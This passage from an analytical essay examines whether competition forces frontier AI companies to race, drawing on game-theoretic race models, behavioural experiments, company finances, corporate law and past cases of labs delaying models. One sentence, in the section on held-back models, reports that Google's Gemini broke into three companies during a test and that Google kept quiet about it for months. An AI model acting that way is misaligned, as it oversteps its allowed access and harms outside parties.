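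Two evenly matched teams that mind losing even slightly will drive each other's safety down to zero, which is close to Latsis's single-exit situation. But a team with a lead can take some precautions, and it can take more if the runner-up minds losing less. A leader could therefore make itself safer by making defeat less painful for its rival. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects.

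More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five would each choose 0.2. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win at its current safety level, so it has less to lose by lowering that level.

The model's most surprising result is that more information about capability can make disaster more likely. With two teams and the same figures, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if everybody knows everything. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety level to stay ahead. The teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to what the others do later, whereas real AI companies watch one another for years, so the result may not carry over to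 them. If it did, making their progress public would be a mistake.

### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react as the race unfolds. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and other preparation, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster may strike. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

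A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. When both firms advance together, each firm's profit grows in proportion to α − β. The firms care only about profit and discount future profit at a rate *r*.

The authors compare two ways of behaving from a level start at the safety threshold. In joint racing, both firms go at full speed for ever. In joint pacing, both advance exactly as fast as safety does. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the two are worth the following multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

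- joint racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)
- joint pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

Suppose α − β is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.25, all per year. Profits grow at 20% a year if both firms race and 10% if both pace. Pacing is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7 years of current profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ), which equals the same amount when the hazard λ is 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster in the first year. Above that hazard, pacing is worth more, because racing adds ten percentage points to annual growth and a hazard of 0.1 cancels them out.

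The firms' actual behavior would also depend on α by itself. The results for α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 are as follows.

| Hazard per year | Joint racing is worth | Joint pacing is worth | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 years' profit | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Either racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4 | 6.7 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In general, the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which are 0.1 and 0.15 in this example. Below the lower boundary, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing whatever the other did. Above the upper boundary, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

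Faster safety research moves both boundaries down. If safety advanced at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the firms would prefer joint pacing at any hazard above 0.05, because they would give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. In this model, funding safety research therefore also makes restraint easier.

### Why both firms may race when neither wants to

At a hazard of 0.12, both firms would be better off if both paced, yet both may race. When the firms are level and one slows down, the other keeps pushing the frontier forward at the same speed, so the danger doesn't change and the slower firm earns less.

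Only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by itself, and only until its rival catches up. Suppose the leader slows from full speed to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing. The leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 15% a year, to avoid a hazard of 12% a year, so slowing is not worthwhile. If both firms slowed, each firm's progress would do less harm to the other's profits. Each would then give up growth of only 10% a year, and slowing would be worthwhile.

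The rational choice therefore depends on what the leader expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a different hazard, which rises as the frontier moves away from safety. A firm with a small lead is worth 0.3448 units if it races immediately and 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and both then race. The firm prefers to race, but slowing would reduce its value by only 1.5%. A chief executive with even a little discretion could accept that loss, though the delay would provide only a short period of safety.

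The firms can escape this trap by making their restraint conditional. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either starts racing. Up to the upper boundary, the threat is credible because a firm facing a racing rival does best by racing too. Under these conditions, two firms can sustain pacing without a law or a contract whenever they prefer it to joint racing.

But they may start too late. Capabilities already above the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and the firms also lose growth while they wait. With a hazard of 0.2 and the other figures unchanged, firms that are level should pause together only if safety can catch up within about two years; otherwise they do better by racing on. In the model, then, more danger does not always make companies more careful. This result depends on the firms caring only about profit. According to the paper, firms that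 gave any weight to society's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In a variation of the model, a firm deploys its new capabilities after a fixed delay, and they stay hidden until then. This lets a firm race in secret. With *g* at 0.5, a firm that races at full speed for a year gains twice as much as its pacing rival. Once the rival finds out, it can match the firm's speed but never close the gap.

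Joint pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, joint pacing at a hazard of 0.12 holds as long as firms cannot hide their progress for more than about three years. At 0.105, where the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, the limit is about eight months. Below 0.1, joint pacing does not hold, however open the firms are.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through evaluators who work inside the company. This supports Amodei's view that access for evaluators is the key step towards pacing. Their conclusion is the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the information to detect cheating and respond, while Armstrong's teams could use it only to judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's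 model fits AI companies better on this point, since these companies publish models, copy one another and revise their plans several times a year. But evaluators would have to report on the pace of progress as well as on safety, or rivals would have nothing to respond to.

### How much slower companies might go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of competition. In the model, three identical labs go through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power, which it chooses at the start, to capability research. A larger share shortens the period but leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, and a lab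 that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Two forces make the labs go faster than they would under a common rule: they are competing for the prize, and a lab that delays alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by delaying together. Gan measured how much of the extra risk comes from the competition by removing the forces one at a time, in both orders. Removing the competition first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count the full danger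 from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the competition closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other.

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's tiny research share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% instead of speeding up to take advantage, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan describes this reduction as much less than a common rule achieves, since it is only 27% as large, but 18 percentage points is a large effect for one company. The rivals might speed up if the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving lab keeps, or if there were more labs.

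Under Gan's formulas, a lab that cuts research to 0.06% lowers its chance of the prize from a third to about 1%. Its expected value falls by only about a fifth, however, because everyone's chance of survival rises. A lab that cuts research to 10% would finish about ten months after its rivals and lose only one or two percent of its expected value, while the industry's risk would drop from 75% to 68%. These losses are small because the assumed danger is so great that even a selfish lab gains a lot from a little more safety. The formulas also leave out investors and lenders, who might abandon a lab long before the takeoff ended.

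### How far to trust the numbers

Most of Gan's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. Gan then set the strength of the contest, the one remaining unknown, so that the labs in the model would choose to spend that half. The contest therefore looks powerful partly because Gan's method attributes to it any research spending that the other forces don't explain.

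The results depend most on the 75% figure. Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of 5 to 10%, although their questions did not assume a race at full speed. When Gan lowers the figure to 25%, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. Below about 12%, no strength of contest makes labs settle on spending half of their computing power on research. The same is true if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the numbers are best read as showing that competition could plausibly change the pace by years.

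Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Under the common rule, each lab would do better by speeding up again, because it would improve its chance of the prize and lose only a small gain in safety. This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that a lab chooses its research share once. If its rivals could see it speed up and respond, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cheating would be less attractive. Gan accepts that allowing strategies to change over time could alter the results.

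Gan also finds that faster racing may partly offset the benefit of rules that improve safety without limiting speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. Adding a common limit on research would bring the risk down to about 4%. Gan expects the White House Accord to leave the race as fast as before because it sets no limit on speed.

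Second, labs would slow to the pace the common rule would set if each published every capability finding immediately. None could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all three, so each would take into account all the danger its research added. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and if they did publish everything, foreign competitors could read it too.

### More companies, and promises that bind

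Adding labs to Gan's model makes the race faster. Two labs would use 11% of their computing power for research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would use 95% and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the total danger at a given research share. If each new lab adds danger of its own, labs may use a smaller share for research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

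*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift some from safety to speed, which makes doom more likely if someone builds AGI. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, as players can in Grace's mixed game.

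This counts against founding another frontier company, but not conclusively. The labs in Gan's model are identical, so the calculation leaves out the Anthropic founders' hope that a careful developer would improve the others.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, a cautious public developer and commitment devices can each improve the outcome in some environments. Commitment devices, which penalize breaking a promise or make it impossible, matter most when a company would gain by cheating even if its rivals kept their word. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, visible progress and a credible threat to resume racing could serve the same purpose.

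### How people behave in races

All these results concern ideal decision-makers, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

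The player who had gone further received 100 units, or the two split them if they tied. But winners and players who tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7. Players in that group still chose Unsafe often.

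The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the data from the 338 players they analysed supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe less often than people facing 60%, and a test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, their main analysis found that the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high, or higher, after the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that people match their rivals, but the effect was weaker in the type of analysis planned beforehand and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

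The evidence for the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and this result was significant in one version of the full analysis but not in the other. The experiment also had no comparison group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition caused the risky choices. Each player risked only their own earnings, whereas in the models one company's disaster ruins everyone.

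*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies competition among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. The database records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. The scientist who publishes first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein used facts known before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the structure would attract.

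Hill and Stein compared projects near the top of this scale with projects near the bottom. The promising ones were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Important proteins might be harder to work on, which could also explain the lower quality, so Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups that were tasked with covering a wide range of proteins and cared less about publishing first. Among these groups' structures, the link between promise and poor quality was weaker. In a separate survey experiment, researchers in several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be competitive.

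Compared with the game, this is better evidence that competition leads skilled people to cut corners. The government-funded groups did the same kind of work under different incentives and took more care, so employers can change how the same people work by changing what they reward.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality by repeating the work, which typically cost $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. AI companies can repair many of their mistakes in the same way, but not the kind of disaster the models describe.

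### When the models leave no choice

Across these models, racing is the only rational choice in a few situations. The companies may be equally advanced and choose only once, as in Armstrong's model with no lead. They may be unable to see a rival's progress soon enough to respond. The frontier may already be so far ahead of safety that waiting would do more harm than good. Or the danger may be small compared with the growth a company would give up by slowing down.

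When the hazard is below the lower boundary, "we have no choice" is the wrong description, because both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing and would turn down a rival's offer to slow down even if they trusted it. Firms race against their own wishes only in the middle range, where joint pacing is also an equilibrium, provided that each firm can observe the other and expects restraint. An executive who says that the danger is grave and that competition forces the company to race is describing that middle range. The models then give the executive a reason to try to change what rivals expect and can observe, but they do not support giving up.

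As in Grace's games, whether a company should race or slow down depends partly on what its leaders believe about the danger. In the worked example, an executive who puts the hazard at 5% a year should race, while one at an otherwise identical company who puts it at 12% should slow down if rivals will. At 20%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher makes the same point by letting readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

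Whether slowing down is rational also depends on how bad a firm's leaders think a disaster would be. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, more than 10% within a decade, amounts to a hazard of slightly more than 1% a year. In the example, a firm that cared only about its profits would race at that level, because it would prefer joint pacing only once the hazard reached 10% a year. If its leaders thought a disaster was ten times as bad as losing the company, that threshold would fall to 1%, and they would prefer joint pacing. The other figures in the example are invented, so it can't show what Anthropic should do. But someone who believes Hubinger's estimate and still prefers that everyone race has made their own judgement about how much other people's lives count, rather than being forced into it by competition.

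## How much room a leading company has

Race models can show whether a company would benefit from slowing down, but an executive also needs to know how much the company could slow down and still survive. In *Managerial Discretion* (1987), Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein tried to reconcile sociologists like Hannan and Freeman, who thought managers changed little, with those like Child, who thought managers had a great deal of choice. Hambrick and Finkelstein argued that the amount of choice depends on the company. In their account, an executive can take an action if the people with power over the company would tolerate it, and those people tolerate more when nobody can be sure which strategy is best.

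Hambrick and Finkelstein traced executives' discretion to their industry, their organisation and the executives themselves. Executives have more room if their industry is growing, has few sellers and offers products that differ. They also have more if their organisation has spare money, and less if it is large, set in its ways or dependent on expensive equipment. Finally, they have more room if they hold a secure position and can think of alternatives. In a 1990 study of 100 companies, Hambrick and Finkelstein found that top managers' tenure was more closely related to strategy in the computer industry than in natural-gas distribution, where regulation and pipelines left managers less to decide.

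By these criteria, AI companies have wide discretion in some respects, because their market is growing fast and has few leading sellers, but little in others, because they have signed enormous contracts for computing power.

### What six weeks are worth

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year. Leads are now much shorter. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 less than three weeks later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release.

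The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, or about 1.7 points every six weeks (15 × 6/52). At that rate, a leader that made no progress for six weeks would lose first place if it had been one point ahead, but keep it if it had been three points ahead. The leading companies often overtake each other within weeks, so a company could easily lose first place by delaying for six weeks.

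A six-week delay would be much less likely to drop the company out of the leading group. According to Epoch AI, open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or five points. A leader that lost six weeks would still be about two and a half months ahead of open models.

Starting a training run six weeks late may also delay the release by less than six weeks. Suppose a run would take 20 weeks on the chips a company has now. If waiting six weeks gives it chips that are 25% faster, the run takes 16 weeks and finishes only two weeks late. Researchers can also improve their methods during the wait, or shorten a later stage. But the delay can grow if the company loses its place in a shared data centre, or if it needs the new model to help build the next one.

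### How easily customers leave

How much losing first place hurts a company depends on how much its customers care. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and many can stop at any time. The five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, which suggests that customers move quickly to a newer Claude. If no newer Claude appeared, some would keep using the old one, so the figure does not measure how many would leave.

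Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much a leading company loses by falling behind. By thezvi's account, customers disliked several of its models and the company struggled against OpenAI. Its revenue still grew by 47% in three months, to $16.96 billion. That was down from about 145% in the previous quarter, but the slowdown was smaller in dollars, from an increase of about $6.8 billion to one of about $5.4 billion. Anthropic's expected stock-market value also fell, from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, partly because growth had slowed. The weak quarter did not threaten the company's survival, but it doesn't show what a weak year would do.

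AI companies compete fiercely on price. OpenAI cut prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received almost two-thirds of the money developers spent there. Many customers will use a cheap model for one task and pay much more for a better one for another, so AI companies are far from perfect competition, in which any extra cost would put a company out of business.

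Some kinds of caution may attract customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) recounts Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can control and understand. If so, making a model more reliable can pay for itself. Withholding a powerful model is less likely to do so, because customers cannot buy it. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) expects safety to become mainly a disadvantage as less constrained rivals advance.

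A company can also survive in second place. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called it unlikely that one winner would take the whole market, partly because most large investors would in effect own shares in all the leading companies. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to one of the sources behind The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Both companies repeatedly lost the lead while growing to this size.

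### Bills that fall due later

A company with very large revenue can still depend on investors if it has promised to spend even more. Anthropic must pay for much of the computing power it has contracted for whether or not it uses it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). About $452 billion of its commitments falls due by the end of 2030, according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026).

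So far, however, Anthropic has hardly touched its investors' money. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It then raised another $107.3 billion in November. A rough calculation shows how long this would last if growth stopped:

1. The company had $131.8 billion at the end of September. With the November money, it has about $239 billion.
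2. Its total costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. If computing took the same share of them as in the first half of the year, everything else costs about $33 billion a year.
3. Commitments add $70 billion in the first year, and then an average of about $118 billion a year until the end of 2030.
4. Revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, or falls below it at once.

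| Revenue from October 2026 | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | About 3.5 years |
| Falls by a quarter, as if the five largest customers left | Just under 3 years |
| Falls by half | About 2.5 years |

The calculation leaves out new borrowing, new contracts and any cuts in spending, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Even so, Anthropic could afford a delay of several months, though not a permanent end to growth. From late 2027 it will need about $150 billion a year to cover its costs, more than twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. Two more quarters of 47% growth would bring revenue almost to that level. If growth falls well short, the company will need lenders or shareholders again, and they may refuse to pay for a slowdown.

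OpenAI has less financial room. It lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026), and relies on technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and other private investors for new money. These investors cannot order Altman to go faster, but they can decline to join the next funding round.

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their profits from advertising and other businesses, so neither would close if an AI model earned nothing for a year. This gives Alphabet's leaders and Zuckerberg more financial room than Altman or Amodei, though Alphabet and Meta have also looked for outside money to build data centres. Hassabis benefits from this room only if Alphabet lets him use it. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, which The Tech Portal valued at more than $100 billion, also gives it a reason to be less afraid than its rivals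 of losing the race. In the terms of Armstrong's race model, the shares reduce Google's "enmity" towards Anthropic, which should make Google more willing to take precautions.

### One company lists and the other waits

Anthropic's public listing removed one source of pressure to chase short-term profit. Investors who bought its new shares cannot ask for their money back. They can sell the shares to someone else, but the founders' special share means that they cannot vote the management out. A falling share price would still hurt Anthropic, because it pays its staff partly in shares and may want to sell more of them later. The founders would also lose a great deal. Together they own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

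In its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to potential investors, Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. Shareholders who later complain about a delay will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned. But the prospectus also gave them reasons to expect fast development. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not pace development alone and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to make AI improve itself. He thought Anthropic understated how much it would give up for safety.

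Anthropic has plenty of discretion over how it divides its computing power. In its prospectus, the company says it must share out limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. About 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Doubling that to 12% would cut the computing power left for other research by about 6%. Even if progress slowed in the same proportion, Anthropic would fall behind by only about three weeks over a year. If its executives can accept that delay, they cannot say that competition dictates the 6% share.

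OpenAI chose not to go public in 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to do so and cited the company's work on safety and alignment. Later that month he said the company would not rush to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay shows that he could, for a time, turn down the largest source of money open to him. It is weaker evidence about his motives, since waiting also lets OpenAI see how investors treat Anthropic. Because OpenAI still needs money, staying private leaves it dependent on a smaller group of investors.

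### Must directors maximise profit?

The law does not oblige directors to make as much money as possible, even at ordinary corporations, though some people defend the companies by saying it does. American courts apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who merely thinks they made the wrong decision will lose. To overcome the presumption, he has to show a more serious failing, such as a personal conflict of interest or gross carelessness.

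In 1968 an Illinois court heard a complaint from a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team. Every other major-league team played most of its weekday home games at night, which drew larger crowds, but the Cubs' president refused to install lights. He reportedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the case, refusing to second-guess his decision just because all his competitors had decided otherwise.

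Directors' freedom has limits. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the controlling owners of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, who had defended a measure against another shareholder by openly arguing that the site existed to serve its community rather than to make money. Directors also have less freedom when they sell a company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. He says its directors would have had a duty to accept Elon Musk's offer even if they had distrusted him, because it was so high. But directors who delay an AI model to avoid lawsuits, sabotage or the loss of customers' trust are plainly serving the company, and a court would be unlikely to interfere.

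The law can even require some caution. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company whose directors ignored the risk of dangerous models might face a similar claim. Gadinis argues in his lecture slides, *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), that corporate governance already regulates AI. Leo Strine, the judge who wrote the Blue Bell opinion, is more cautious about relying on corporate governance and stresses the continuing importance of outside regulation (Strine 2025).

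Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors still more freedom. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. In its 2021 charter, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic promised to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity. A board could cite the word "responsibly" to justify a delay, but it would have trouble reconciling a decision to give up AI altogether with the promise to develop it.

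But this duty does little to force a reluctant board to slow down. Courts generally accept any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the board strikes this balance, and members of the public cannot. The law therefore protects executives who slow down for the sake of humanity, and in most cases it also protects those who do not.

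OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its agreement with California's attorney general. When its directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. These are the questions on which an executive might say that the law compels speed. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them.

Anthropic's trust has less power than its board majority suggests. It elects three of the seven directors by itself. It also nominates a fourth, but Boston 25 News reports that the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director. Gadinis points out that the trust cannot make the directors' everyday decisions. The trust might not have the votes to stop the founders from racing, though it would have little reason to stop them from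 slowing down.

### Does profit wear these structures down?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards maximising profit despite their unusual structures. It argues that these structures limit the power of shareholders but not that of "superstakeholders", people and firms with a large stake in a start-up's future profits. Superstakeholders can put pressure on a company without a vote, because employees paid partly in shares can leave together and a partner that supplies computing power can withhold it.

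Two other Harvard scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, have nearly the opposite worry. In a paper whose abstract LexBlog reprints, they argue that these companies let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. They found only one earlier case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Fortune (2026) recounts, and Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and their own cause.

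The case partly supports each side. The directors put their mission before profit and sacrificed a great deal to do so, which shows that such structures can affect what a company does. But they lost because their parent company, Unilever, could bypass them. Anthropic has no parent company, and its outside shareholders don't have the votes to do what Unilever did. The superstakeholders can still apply pressure, but by persuading or threatening the founders rather than overruling them.

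Anthropic's own record is mixed too. Dubach describes how in early 2026 it replaced its main safety pledge with a framework it can change, which fits the drift argument. At about the same time, it refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and went to court when the US Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. A company controlled entirely by profit would probably have given way. The drift argument is best read as a warning that a company's discretion shrinks as more people depend on its growth, and Anthropic's listing has added many such people.

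### More than one way to survive

The leading AI companies have several ways to stay in business, unlike the people in Latsis's burning theatre, who had only one way out. Anthropic charges high prices and sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI has a large consumer audience and has cut its prices. Google and Meta can draw on profits from their other businesses, while Moonshot sells cheaper, less advanced models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on ever larger models is the best way to sell AI. These companies form an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, so they can follow different strategies and make expensive mistakes without going out of business.

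A leading company can probably survive a delay of weeks or months, give more computing power to safety, or hold back one dangerous model. If it stopped for several years, it would be unable to pay for its contracts and would lose its customers to competitors. OpenAI would reach that point sooner than Anthropic, and Google much later than either.

This judgement rests on how the market has worked so far, which is the strongest reason to doubt it. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a short delay will put a company further behind. At three times the current pace, six weeks of progress would be about five points on Epoch's index, as much as the current lead over open models. Leaders who expect such an acceleration have more room to slow down before it starts than they will afterwards.

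## What happened when companies held back

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each held back a model or stopped some of their training because of the harm it might do. All four are still among the leading companies, which supports the estimate that a leader can survive a delay of weeks or months. Their survival is much weaker evidence about longer delays, because companies are unlikely to choose a delay they expect to ruin them.

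Outsiders also see only the cases that companies announce or reporters uncover. In September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company could keep quiet about a pause, or about a decision not to pause, just as Google kept quiet about this incident for four months.

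### Caution before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released one. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but did not open it to the public. Two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed for a release. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives told them the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, and the two left to found Character.AI. Google also had commercial reasons to wait. It earned most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have drawn people away from those results. False answers would also have hurt Google's reputation more than a little-known lab's.

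Google changed course within months of OpenAI launching ChatGPT. In February 2023 it announced a rival chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that contained an error about a space telescope. Alphabet's shares fell by about 8% in a day. Investors may have disliked the mistake, the late start or both, so the fall does not show what they thought of Google's earlier caution. Google opened Bard to the public in March. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and some of his colleagues. By waiting, Google lost the lead in a market it might have created, but its advertising profits gave it time to catch up.

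Anthropic had no such profits when it made a similar choice. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. When it opened Claude to outside users in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic thus held Claude back while a release might have pushed other companies to go faster, and released it after OpenAI had already pushed them.

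By holding Claude back, Anthropic delayed the rush that followed ChatGPT by perhaps half a year and let OpenAI win over the general public. Nobody knows whether Claude would have caused the same excitement. The decision did not stop Anthropic from catching up, and by the autumn of 2026 it was earning more than OpenAI.

OpenAI was also holding back a model in the same months. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work and testing. In the middle of this period it launched ChatGPT, so it set off the race with a weaker model while it was still being careful with its best one. It had also asked forecasters how releasing GPT-4 might speed up competition. According to the document that OpenAI published with the model, they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, but OpenAI did not wait. GPT-4 then had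 no clear equal for about a year, so the time spent on testing had done the company little harm. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer with a long lead loses little by taking precautions.

A later case shows how hard it can be to tell safety motives from commercial ones. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open model, saying that it needed more time for safety tests. A developer cannot recall an open model, because anyone can copy it. But the Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled its Kimi K2 only hours before, and The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that K2 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on complex tasks. OpenAI therefore also had a commercial reason to improve its model before people compared the two. One of its research leaders wrote that the company wanted a model it was proud of "along every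 axis", which covers both motives. OpenAI released the model about a month later.

### Promises to pause

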